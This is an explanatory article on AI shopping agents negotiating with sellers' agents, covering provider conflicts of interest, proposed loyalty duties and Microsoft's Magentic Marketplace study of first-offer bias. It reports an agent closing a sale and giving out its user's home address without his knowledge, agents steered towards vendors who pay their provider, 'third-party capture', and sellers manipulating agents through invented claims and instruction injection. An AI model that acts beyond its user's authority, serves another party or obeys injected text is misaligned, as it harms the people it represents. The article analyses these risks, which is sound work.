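# Divided loyalty and manipulation when AI buyer agents deal with sellers' agents

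## Who each agent works for in a purchase made between agents

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks without waiting for instructions at every step. Some consumers now use agents to shop, bargain and pay, and some businesses use agents to answer questions and make offers. When a consumer's agent buys from a business's agent, the two act for parties whose interests partly conflict, and the companies behind the agents may also earn money from the deal. Human brokers and estate agents pose the same problem, since they can sometimes gain by serving their clients badly.

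One such agent is Muse, which Meta released in September 2026. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes how Muse found a cheaper plan, similar to the current one, from the columnist's internet provider. Muse then asked whether it should call the company's hotline and "ask for the retention team", the staff who try to keep customers from leaving, often with a discount.

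The columnist is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Firms can be principals too. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on markets with AI agents, applies the word to anyone who deploys an agent. Muse is the buyer agent, which searches, bargains or pays for a buyer, and Meta is its provider, the company that builds or operates it. The internet company is the vendor. If it answered Muse's call with an AI system instead of a person, that system would be a seller agent, which answers questions, makes offers or bargains for a vendor. The broader term remote agent covers any agent that runs on another party's systems, so that the buyer agent can reach it only by messages.

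Meta also has a stake in the outcome. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while consumers pay only for heavier use or more advanced models. Shopping is already the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase is over $200.

### From the request to the report

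Suppose an office manager wants lunch on Friday for eight people, one of whom has a nut allergy. She would pay up to $100. A caterer would take the job for $60 or more. Neither knows the other's limit.

The office manager starts by telling her buyer agent what she wants, but the agent may not get all of it right. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people cannot state all their preferences, and that agents misread some of what people do state. The agent may also know things that she left out of the request. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that remembers details a person mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions. Meta stores that memory on a cloud machine it runs. It says that it keeps the data away from its advertising systems, and that a later version will encrypt everything with a key that only the user holds. So far, she has paid the provider either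 nothing or a subscription fee.

The buyer agent next searches a directory, a list of vendors or their agents, and gets back names and short descriptions that the vendors may have written themselves. Whoever runs the directory knows why one caterer stands above another. The buyer agent sees the order without the reasons, and the office manager may see neither. Money can already change hands at this point. Shopping platforms collect referral fees from sellers today, and Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, think it very likely that paid priority will influence rankings wherever a strong intermediary controls how agents find each other. (Their essay, from Microsoft Research, calls buyer agents "assistant agents" and seller agents "service agents".)

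The office manager's agent then asks whether the kitchen can keep nuts out of the whole order and whether the price includes delivery. The caterer's agent knows the costs, the menu and how busy Friday is, and it may know the lowest price the caterer would take. It does not know the office manager's spending limit. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) set up the simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* the same way, so buyer agents started without knowing prices and seller agents started without knowing budgets.

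But the caterer may learn a lot about the buyer before it quotes. According to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* (2025), Visa's rules let a buyer agent tell a merchant that it intends to look at or buy a particular product, and whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the merchant before. The agent can also choose to send payment data. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, are drafting another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, a buyer agent can begin as a guest, which may be enough to ask about stock or returns. For anything that involves an account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the agent may only read or also make changes. The business decides whether the agent deals with its web pages, a software interface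 or the business's own agent.

The caterer's agent now makes an offer that lists dishes, quantities and a price. The buyer agent can accept it, propose a lower price, try another caterer or go back to its principal. Meta says Muse checks with the person before it buys. How much that check protects the office manager depends on what the agent shows her. If she sees only a $92 offer and a request for approval, she learns that the price is under her limit, but not that another caterer, whom the agent never contacted, would have quoted $75.

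Once the office manager approves, her money goes to the vendor through a payment company. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payment firm Stripe, which issues a single-use card number to hide her real card details. If the company that runs her agent charges the vendor for the sale, it receives part of what she paid.

Last, the buyer agent reports what it did. Meta promises users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Such a log can show which caterers the agent wrote to and what they answered. It doesn't include the directory's reasons for its ranking or anything a caterer's agent knew and withheld.

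### Open opposition and divided loyalty

A seller's agent is not disloyal to the buyer merely because it seeks a high price. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* describes a live demonstration in which Muse connected with the AI agent of Rocket, a mortgage company, and obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive within moments. Rocket's agent serves Rocket. A borrower's agent that takes this into account can treat the other agent's statements as a lender's and look for a second quote. Rocket's agent could still lie, but that would be dishonest rather than disloyal, because it never owed the borrower the best mortgage on the market.

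When the buyer agent gives a remote agent a job to do for the buyer, the remote agent can have divided loyalty, meaning that it serves one party while it, or its operator, gains from serving another. Suppose the office manager's agent asks an event-planning company's agent to choose the caterer, and the company collects a commission from some caterers but not others. The planning agent is supposed to advise her while it earns money for the company. A repair shop's agent is in the same position when it diagnoses a faulty laptop and then quotes for the repair. Economists call such repairs credence goods because the customer may be unable to judge, even afterwards, whether the work was necessary.

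The buyer's own agent has divided loyalty too if its provider earns from sellers. Meta is moving towards this position. International Business Times Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as expecting to "profit by taking a small fee from transactions". It also describes Muse for Small Business, a version that talks to customers and manages stock for shop owners, so Meta could operate the agents on both sides of a sale. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent provided by the platform hosting the sale a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. They contrast it with a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions from site to site. The bowling-shoe agent has better access to the platform's data and takes less effort to set up, but it is the one they expect to steer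 people towards what suits the platform.

A planned fee is not evidence that Muse favours anyone, and the provider's incentives depend heavily on the form of the fee. If every vendor paid the same percentage, the provider would have little reason to prefer one caterer to another at the same price, though it would still gain when users bought something instead of nothing, or paid more. If only some vendors paid, it would gain by sending users to those. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, has also spoken of a fee when Muse saves people money. Meta would then earn more from a lower bill, but it would also gain by overstating the saving. In the columnist's case, a discount from the retention team might earn Meta a share of the saving under her scheme and nothing under a fee on new sales. Lindsay Owens, who heads the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, told CBS News' *How people are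 using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that companies could be steering users towards products that earn them commissions. She described a risk that follows from the incentives and did not point to a company that had done it. The law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents in this position.

### What a leaked limit costs

A buyer's reservation price is the most the buyer would pay, and a seller's is the least the seller would accept. For the lunch, these are $100 and $60. The $40 difference is the surplus, and the agreed price determines how it is divided. At a price of *p* dollars, the office manager keeps 100 − *p* and the caterer keeps *p* − 60. If the buyer's reservation price were below the seller's, there would be no surplus and no price would suit both.

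She keeps $30 of the $40 if the price is $70, but only $5 if it is $95. The lunch is the same and both prices are within her limit, so an agent that merely stays under budget can still lose her most of the benefit.

The provider's fee comes out of the same $40. The table assumes the vendor pays a 5 percent fee, which is a round number for illustration and not Meta's rate.

| Agreed price | Buyer keeps | Provider's fee | Caterer keeps after the fee |
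|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $3.50 | $6.50 |
| $80 | $20 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| $95 | $5 | $4.75 | $30.25 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, the office manager loses $25 and her agent's provider gains $1.25. That gives the provider little incentive to have its agent bargain badly, and it would risk losing users if it let them overpay. The incentive is stronger in the choice of vendor, because at $80 the provider earns $4 if the caterer pays the fee and nothing otherwise.

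Suppose the office manager's buyer agent opens with "lunch for eight, under $100". The caterer's agent can quote $95 and refuse to go lower. If she has no other offer, she is still better off accepting, because $95 is $5 less than the most she would pay. But if another caterer quotes $75 for an equally good lunch, she has no reason to pay the first one more than that, even if its agent knows her limit.

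Sellers can also estimate a buyer's limit from the customer's history. The Business Times notes that US retailers use AI to find out which consumers will stay or go at a given price. Agents can also disclose private information themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer his home address and told the buyer he was home. This is one anecdote, and it involves a seller's agent disclosing an address rather than a price. But Muse made the kind of error that would lose a bargain, because it disclosed what the other side asked for without checking whether Robb wanted it known.

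A buyer agent cannot protect its principal by telling the seller nothing. A caterer, for example, has to know about an allergy to provide a suitable lunch. Shahidi and colleagues note that vendors who learn more about what people want can match them better but can also charge them more, and expect some buyer agents to withhold information to get a better price.

### Steering, upselling and withholding

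An agent with something to gain can influence a buyer in less obvious ways than lying. One is steering, which means moving the buyer towards an option because it pays the agent's side, when another would serve the buyer as well or better. The event-planning agent steers if it recommends a $90 caterer who pays commission over a $75 caterer who does not, when both can handle the order.

Upselling means getting the buyer to take more than they asked for, or a more expensive version. A caterer's agent upsells when it receives an order for eight and proposes portions for twelve "to be safe." Sometimes the buyer is glad, for instance if the food ran out at last month's lunch, so an upsell alone does not prove bad service.

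Withholding means leaving out something the agent knows and the buyer would want to know before deciding. An internet company's agent withholds if it renews a customer's plan without mentioning a similar one that costs less. Withholding is the hardest of these practices to notice from outside, because every sentence in the exchange may be true.

### Questions that no listing answers

The argument for letting agents deal with each other is that they can spare people the effort of asking. Rothschild and colleagues describe a consumer who wants a new tax preparer but stays with one she doesn't much like because switching would mean explaining her finances all over again. They also note that caterers often have only a basic contact form on their websites and leave special requests to a person who follows up later. An office manager will not call fifteen caterers to ask about nuts, but her agent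 can write to all of them and may find a dish or delivery time that none of them lists.

Shahidi and colleagues extend the argument to bargaining. People settle early partly because their time is scarce, whereas an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them far in advance, such as haggling in January 2026 over rentals for the summer of 2027. They also expect agents to choose better among contracts such as phone plans, where firms profit from customers who misjudge their own use. These are economists' predictions rather than measurements. They also warn that firms may respond to capable buyer agents by making prices harder to compare, and they leave open the net effect on welfare.

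Rothschild and colleagues point out that two agents may be technically able to talk about anything and still not be free to talk to each other. A firm that gives away buyer agents could restrict which seller agents they may contact, much as app stores control what runs on a phone. They call the result an "agentic walled garden". The alternative is an open "web of agents", in which any agent can deal with any other. Vendors can also block buyer agents. CBS News reports that Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase are among the businesses that have banned agents from carrying out transactions for consumers.

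## Four views of what makes a buyer agent faithful

A business that accepts buyer agents may still overcharge the people they represent. An agent represents its principal faithfully when it acts in the principal's real interests, stays within its authority, and reports truthfully on what it did. Researchers, lawyers and consumer groups have sought this through more capable models, better market rules, a duty of loyalty on the company behind the agent, and leaving the final decision to the person. Few of them rely on only one remedy. The Microsoft researchers who built the simulated market Magentic Marketplace gave arguments for three.

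### Better models

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses in that simulation to "agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives". In their setting, a mistake is a purchase that leaves out something the customer required, or that costs more than another that would have met the same requirements. Even if everyone who built the office manager's agent wanted her to do well, it could still make a mistake by ordering from a kitchen that handles nuts, or by paying $92 without contacting the caterer who would have quoted $75.

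If mistakes cause the losses, the remedy is an agent that reads the whole menu, asks about nuts, waits for other quotes and gives less weight to an award it cannot confirm. A provider can improve its model for all its users at once, without waiting for legislation or for rivals to adopt a common standard. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, lends this view some support, concluding that "model quality mattered much more" than how people told their agents to bargain.

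Greater ability might also prevent failures that look like betrayal. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe "third-party capture", in which an agent ends up serving the party across the table. A human broker does this for a bribe or a promise of future business. An AI agent can do it with no motive at all, because it has no secure way to verify who its user is and processes a stranger's message together with the user's request. Muse may have failed in this way when it gave a keyboard buyer its user's home address. (Hua also worked on Magentic Marketplace.)

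But the Microsoft simulation was very unlikely to find disloyal buyer agents, because the researchers instructed each one to get its customer the most value and no provider in the simulation earned commissions from vendors. The result shows that an agent can lose its customer money without any conflict of interest, but not how much a conflict would add to the loss. The researchers also don't claim that better models would be enough, and they call for advancing "both agents and market mechanisms".

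### Rules for the market

Market rules determine who may contact whom, what each side must prove and how offers reach the buyer. In Magentic Marketplace, only buyer agents can search for a trading partner or send a payment, and only seller agents can send a formal offer. A caterer's agent therefore cannot approach the office manager's agent first, and the manager's agent can ask for a lower price only in an ordinary message. Bansal and colleagues suggest letting sellers search for customers too. They write that "small changes in protocols lead to meaningful outcome differences". They reason that the order of search results becomes critical if agents tend to accept the first proposal, and that the market needs some system for establishing trust if agents are easy to manipulate.

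Good rules could protect people with weak agents. Suppose the directory collected caterers' quotes until noon and sent them all together, with delivery included in each price. A caterer would gain nothing by answering faster, and the office manager's agent would not have to decide how long to wait. If the directory also checked hygiene ratings before listing them, a weak model would be as safe as a strong one from invented ratings.

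Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argue that companies are already setting such rules by default. Industry built the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and put easy connection ahead of security and governance. The protocols do not restrict companies' commercial use of data collected through agents or require anyone to be loyal to the user. *Designing Loyalty* warns that without such safeguards, "protocol design choices become de facto governance".

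The brief gives identity as an example. An agent today presents the credentials that its user gave it, so a merchant sees only the user and cannot refuse a request that exceeds what the user authorised. The brief proposes that merchants should be able to verify the user, the company that controls the agent and the scope of the agent's authority. A mandate, which records what the principal has authorised and within what limits, could show the merchant that scope. The office manager's mandate might cover one lunch on Friday for at most $100. A caterer who could read it would know the manager's reservation price, so a rule that prevents unauthorised spending could also weaken the manager's bargaining position. A payment company could avoid this by checking the limit itself and telling the caterer only whether the purchase was within it.

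Someone also has to write and enforce the rules, and a company that sells priority in its directory has a reason to write them in its own favour. The "agentic walled gardens" that Rothschild and colleagues described would also have rules.

### A duty owed to the user

A highly capable agent can still work for the wrong party. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts the user's interests first. Patients and clients confide in doctors and lawyers because they expect this kind of loyalty. The paper argues that an AI assistant could in principle be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

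The company behind the assistant does have interests, so the paper looks at how that company earns its money. Revenue that depends on what the assistant does will tend to conflict with loyalty. The conflict goes away if revenue depends only on whether people use the assistant, as with a flat subscription or the price of a phone that includes it. By this test, Meta's planned fee on sales that Muse completes would create a conflict.

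Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from the fact that nobody can write instructions for every contingency. An agent therefore has to interpret its instructions, and it may interpret them in someone else's favour. A general duty of loyalty means the user does not have to forbid each way of being shortchanged. The office manager should not have to add "and do not favour caterers who pay Meta" to her request for lunch. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But companies build them for profit, and he concludes that by default they lack, at least towards their users, the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents.

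The company deploying an agent can create such a conflict through the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that secret instructions there may contradict the user's. The paper proposes training agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would mean breaking the law.

Aguirre and colleagues doubt that it is enough for providers to declare their conflicts of interest. They expect that providers would bury the declarations in terms of use that nobody reads, or repeat them until people dismissed them, as people do with European privacy notices. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that a user may never see the options her agent passed over. They therefore want a duty that governs conduct, and they place it on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages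 with. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent and avoid steering users towards partners in ways that materially harm the users. They could use data from the agent's work only for the user's task unless the user agreed to other uses, and they would need consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, is working with Stanford University to turn the idea into prototypes and tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes the risk as agents "optimized for vendors, platforms, or hidden incentives rather than the people they represent". Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* treats the software and the organisation that operates it as one system, so an agent with a well-behaved model would still be disloyal if its operator took kickbacks. Consumer Reports' *Building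 Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa, which are among the companies that might bear the duty, as participants in one workshop.

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the same initiative, Greenwood (2026) proposes that providers write specific promises into their contracts, such as "no recommendation influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure". Testers could then check whether an agent kept these promises without waiting for courts to decide whether AI agents owe fiduciary duties. Greenwood found no leading AI company that accepted such duties in its consumer terms.

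People who favour loyalty disagree about how much it demands. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a meeting where participants debated whether an agent need only "do no harm" or must actively advance the consumer's interests. An agent that took no commission and bought the first reasonable lunch might meet the weaker standard, but the stronger one would require it to look for the $75 quote.

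Loyalty to a user can also hurt other people. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a man has accidentally arranged to dine with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the visitor's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant would reflect its user's values and manners, which normally include some regard for others. They admit that this would not restrain users who have no such regard, and that a person's "best interest" is hard to define or measure.

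Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can meet the duties at all. The model's trainer, its host, the developer and the user all shape what an agent does, but none alone fits the legal role of the agent. This objection is stronger against treating the software as a loyal agent than against holding companies responsible for it. Cheong and colleagues themselves want the law to redistribute responsibility among the companies involved.

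### Leaving the decision to the person

Bartholomew and Becher, law professors at the University at Buffalo and Victoria University of Wellington, worry more that shopping agents "may succeed too well" than that they will fail. Shopping lets people exercise judgement, look forward to things and express ethical commitments, and the brands they choose help shape who they are. An agent that chooses for them takes some of this away, even if it finds a better price. The office manager may want to choose her own wedding caterer even if she doesn't mind letting an agent pick Friday's sandwiches.

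Bartholomew and Becher also observe that companies design shopping agents to influence customers as well as assist them. Neither writer asks people to approve every purchase. They write that consumers seem to want to choose how engaged they are, and a person can do that while delegating the purchases she finds tedious.

A more practical reason to keep people involved is that agents make mistakes. Bansal and colleagues infer from their agents' mistakes that agents should "assist rather than replace human decision-making", especially when the stakes are high, and that agents could gain autonomy as they become more trustworthy. Anthropic let the agents in Project Deal close deals without asking anyone, but said it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. This argument weakens as agents improve, while Bartholomew and Becher's still applies, because a person who wants to choose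 for herself loses something even when the agent chooses well.

However, Kolt notes that an agent's requests for clarification can take away much of what the principal gained by delegating. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a general requirement of human approval because it would undermine the purpose of having agents.

### Four explanations for one overpriced lunch

Suppose the office manager pays $92 for a lunch that another caterer would have sold her for $75. Her agent may have failed to ask that caterer for a quote. The market may have closed the sale as soon as the first quote arrived. The agent may have passed over the cheaper caterer because it pays the provider no fee. Or the agent may have had both quotes and chosen the more expensive one itself, for a dessert she did not want. The bill is the same in each case, and several of these may have happened together. A researcher could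 separate them by substituting a stronger model, having the directory send all the quotes at once, removing the fee, or letting the office manager choose from the full list.

The remedies are compatible, and some depend on each other. A loyal provider with a poor model will still miss the cheaper caterer, which is why the Loyal Agents project pairs loyalty with a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm. Kolt discusses training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. Such agents would make fewer mistakes and leave more decisions to people. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* likewise describes loyal agents that would help people "understand their options, and make informed choices". The four views differ on which remedies can work alone and which should come first.

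### What evidence would count

First-offer bias, in which an agent accepts the first acceptable offer without waiting to compare others, can help test the four views. The competence view gains support if stronger models wait where weaker ones do not under the same rules, and loses support if the strongest models also take the first offer. The case for market rules is stronger if sending all the offers together solves the problem for every model, and weaker if agents choose badly even with the offers side by side. First-offer bias in an agent whose provider earns nothing from vendors would show that removing conflicts of interest is not enough. But an agent that compares offers well except when one vendor pays its provider would show that loyalty matters. Leaving the decision to the person helps if she chooses better than her agent, but does little if she approves whatever it presents first.

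A seller may also try to manipulate the agent with an invented award, a scare about a rival, or instruction injection, which is text placed in a message or listing so that the agent obeys it as a command. Better models look like the answer if more capable models resist manipulation better, even when the tactics are new. Verification rules would help if they protected agents that believe false claims, but they would achieve little if sellers switched to claims that nobody can check. A ban on commissions would not help when an agent gives in even though its provider earns nothing from the sale. But evidence that a provider tolerated manipulation by vendors who paid it would suggest that divided loyalty is the problem. Keeping the buyer in charge protects her only if she notices false claims that her agent missed, rather than believing them when she reads its summary.

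Better models can fix buyers' losses only if buyers still gain when sellers upgrade too. Two able agents might find a lunch that suits both sides better and still divide the surplus as before. If buyers gain only by having the stronger agent, someone with a weaker one will always lose. Fixed public prices might protect that person, which would favour market rules, unless the stronger agent could still gain an advantage on quality or extras. Where one provider serves both sides, evidence that it gave paying vendors the better model would support a duty of loyalty. If buyers still did badly when both sides had the same model, unequal models would not be the cause. If the office manager took over the bargaining herself, a better price would support leaving the decision to her, and a worse one would count against it.

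Expert sellers, such as the laptop repair shop, are a hard case for rules. Separating diagnosis from repair, or making the shop liable for needless work, succeeds only if the same seller agents then overcharge less and the shop doesn't recover the money in other ways. A competent buyer agent might manage without such rules by asking for test results or a second diagnosis, unless only the shop has the facts the agent needs. If the shop tells its agent to put the customer first and the profitable overcharging stops, that is a reason to extend duties of loyalty to remote agents that give advice. If the overcharging continues, stating the duty is not enough. The customer's final say protects her only if she can tell, perhaps with a second opinion, whether a repair is necessary.

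A researcher could test whom the provider serves by changing only which caterers pay commission, while keeping the model, the caterers and the prices the same. If the agent then favours the caterers that pay, the loyalty view is right about that provider, and a more capable model might only steer people more skilfully. If its choices stay the same, mistakes and market rules become likelier explanations for any losses. If its choices shift at first but return to normal once the market bans paid ranking, the rule has protected the user as a duty of loyalty would. If the steering continues in another form, the rule has failed. Telling the user about the commission would be enough if she then chose differently, but Aguirre and colleagues and Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone can do this.

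Evidence can settle only part of what an agent should decide alone. Agents should ask more if people often overrule them and end up better off, but asking more will not help if people approve requests without reading them. An agent can also be too cautious, and Greenwood describes a tension between the duty to carry out a task and the duty to stay within its scope. Falling error rates would support more freedom for capable agents, unless the remaining errors were costly and hard to reverse. A spending limit enforced by a payment company might replace many approvals, which would favour rules, unless most bad purchases fell within the limit. A user would also need a duty of loyalty if her approval did not stop the agent from steering her towards vendors who paid its provider, though the duty would be less urgent if a quick look were enough to stop it. Bartholomew and Becher's argument could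 hold even if agents were proven to choose better than people do, but it would be weaker if people who handed over their shopping did not miss doing it.

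## Do buyer agents compare offers or accept the first?

In Magentic Marketplace, a market that Microsoft researchers simulated in October 2025, most buyer agents paid whichever vendor sent the first formal offer. This is the main evidence for first-offer bias. It would have cost customers money only if later offers were better, and the published study doesn't establish whether they were.

### The simulated market

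Bansal and colleagues built the market around a central server, and each agent is a separate program that connects to it. A seller agent registers with a name and a short description of its business. Agents can take five actions: search for businesses, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. An order proposal is a formal offer that lists items, quantities and prices. A buyer agent accepts it by sending a payment that identifies the proposal.

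A buyer agent receives replies when it fetches its messages. Once it has one offer, it can pay immediately or fetch again to see whether another vendor has answered.

The researchers invented all the customers and businesses so that they could control what each one wanted or sold. One set consists of Mexican restaurants and their customers, and the other consists of home improvement contractors and their customers. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. For example, one customer asks for crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. For every customer, the researchers created several businesses that sell all the items she wants, along with some she doesn't. They drew prices separately for each business, so the same order can cost more at one than at another. Only some of these businesses also have the amenities she wants.

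The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents ran on models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and Alibaba (two small Qwen3 models). The researchers ran each experiment five times.

Each buyer agent received its customer's request, the average total price of the items, and instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. It could therefore tell from a single offer whether the price was above average.

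### How the study scores a purchase

Bansal and colleagues measure what a customer gains from a purchase, her utility, in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is how much meeting the whole request is worth to her, so it serves as her reservation price. The researchers set it at twice the average price of the items, so a customer who pays the average price gains as much as the vendor takes in.

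Suppose an order costs $20 on average, which makes its value $40. Three vendors make offers:

| Offer | Fit | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives first, meets every requirement | 1 | $24 | $16 |
| Arrives third, meets every requirement | 1 | $17 | $23 |
| Has no live music | 0 | $15 | −$15 |

Compared with taking the third offer, an agent that takes the first loses its customer $7, and one that buys the cheapest meal without asking about music loses her $38. The formula therefore penalizes failing to check what the customer wants far more than accepting an offer too early. It is also harsher than real life, where most people would get some value from a good dinner without music. In Microsoft's announcement of the study, Bansal and colleagues call the set-up a starting point and invite other researchers to try richer measures.

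Consumer welfare, the study's main yardstick, is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

### Welfare under perfect and ordinary search

The researchers compared two ways of finding businesses. With "perfect search", each buyer agent receives the three businesses that best match the request. With ordinary search, the agent writes its own query, gets pages of ten results matched on menu items, and then chooses which businesses to contact.

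They compare the results with simple rules that need no agent. One rule picks at random among businesses that sell the items, another picks the cheapest of those businesses without checking amenities, and a third picks at random among businesses that have both the items and the amenities. The best possible result comes from always buying from the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

With ordinary search, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models did better than the first two rules. They could beat the cheapest-menu rule because they asked vendors about things the menu did not show. With perfect search, several models came close to the best possible result. The paper names GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the announcement names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and both Claude models. In the restaurant market, the small GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o with either kind of search. The smaller Qwen3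 model did well with perfect search but did worse when its own search returned unsuitable businesses. The larger Qwen3 model did badly with both kinds of search. It sometimes stopped before paying, and sometimes bought from several businesses without evident reason for choosing them.

These results suggest that agents sometimes compare sellers. If offers arrived in an order unrelated to price, an agent that always took the first suitable one would do about as well as the rule that picks at random among suitable businesses. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that rule. Price probably influenced some of their choices, perhaps before any formal offer arrived, since a seller agent can list its prices in an ordinary text message.

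### More search results, worse purchases

More search results lowered welfare for every model Bansal and colleagues tested, even though software can read a hundred listings as easily as a person reads three. When they raised the number of results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market with 100 customers, welfare fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, meaning it did little working-out before acting, so its result may understate what it could do.

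The announcement gives approximate levels, on a scale where the best possible result is about 2,200:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | about 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5 to 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10 to 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5 to 10 |

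(For GPT-5 with 100 results, the announcement's text has 1,400 and its chart about 1,100. The chart agrees with the paper's 44 percent.)

The researchers suspect that first-offer bias contributes to the fall. An agent with a long list contacts more vendors that suit its customer poorly, so an early offer is more likely to be a bad one. If the agent accepts early offers, the customer does worse than with a short list. The researchers also suggest that some models lose track when a long list and many conversations fill their working memory.

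The table fits this account only in part. Gemini wrote to far more vendors than the others, and its customers lost about a fifth of their welfare, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to few and its customers lost two-thirds. The researchers report that Claude Sonnet 4 frequently contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. High prices alone would hardly explain its customers' loss, which averages $12 per customer across the 100 customers, because the gap between an expensive offer and a cheap one in the $20 example is $7. Unsuitable purchases, or no purchase at all, would explain it more easily. Waiting for more offers would not have helped an agent that had written to the wrong restaurants.

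### Which offer the agents took

To test for first-offer bias directly, the researchers recorded whether each buyer agent paid for the first, second or third proposal it received. Microsoft published these shares with its announcement:

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
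| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The larger Qwen3 model's results are all zeros, presumably because it failed to complete purchases. GPT-4.1 showed the mildest preference for the first offer in the study. When it hired contractors, it took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. By contrast, a vendor's place in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices.

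Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gives a vendor a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower rivals. They acknowledge that the ratio is 4.5 to 1 in their mildest case. On average, the five models in the table accepted the first offer 92 percent of the time and the third 4 percent of the time, a ratio of 23 to 1, so the claimed range fairly describes the typical model.

A single purchase could change these ratios a lot, though. Every share in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each row describes only about 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer 14 times and the third once. If one more purchase had gone to the third offer instead of the first, its ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5.

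The preference itself is harder to dismiss as chance. An agent that picked at random among three offers would take the first at least 9 times out of 15 in about 3 percent of such tests, so GPT-4.1's result is modest evidence on its own. It would take the first 13 times or more, as Gemini did, in about 3 tests out of 100,000. (This treats the purchases as independent, which is generous if the researchers repeated the same few requests in every run.)

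### When taking the first offer costs nothing

Bansal and colleagues tested list position with three identical businesses, but they do not say whether the offers in the test of arrival order were also identical. If they were, the agents lost nothing by taking the first, and the shares show how agents choose between equally good offers. If the offers differed in price, as they did in the main market, some customers probably overpaid.

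The researchers warn that vendors will put speed ahead of quality because "even superior late-arriving proposals are effectively excluded". A test with identical offers would give this warning some support, since an agent that never looks at the second offer cannot check whether it is better. But such a test could not measure how often agents pass up a better offer or how much customers lose as a result.

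The agents could have waited for more offers, because they could fetch messages without limit. None of the five actions withdraws an offer, so the first one would probably still have been available when the others arrived. The agents were also instructed to find the lowest price, which implies comparing offers. But the paper describes no instruction to wait and no information about how many offers to expect. The result therefore shows what agents do when waiting isn't mentioned. It is an open question whether adding one sentence, such as "do not pay until every vendor has replied", would change the result, but it would be easy to test.

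An agent might also have compared vendors before any formal offer arrived. Suppose it asks three restaurants for their prices by text message, then requests a proposal only from the cheapest. It would accept the first proposal it received, and the study would count a well-informed choice as first-offer bias. Bansal and colleagues think the agents settled for the first acceptable offer. That is more likely when three proposals arrived and the agent had asked little beforehand, but we can't tell the two explanations apart from the shares alone.

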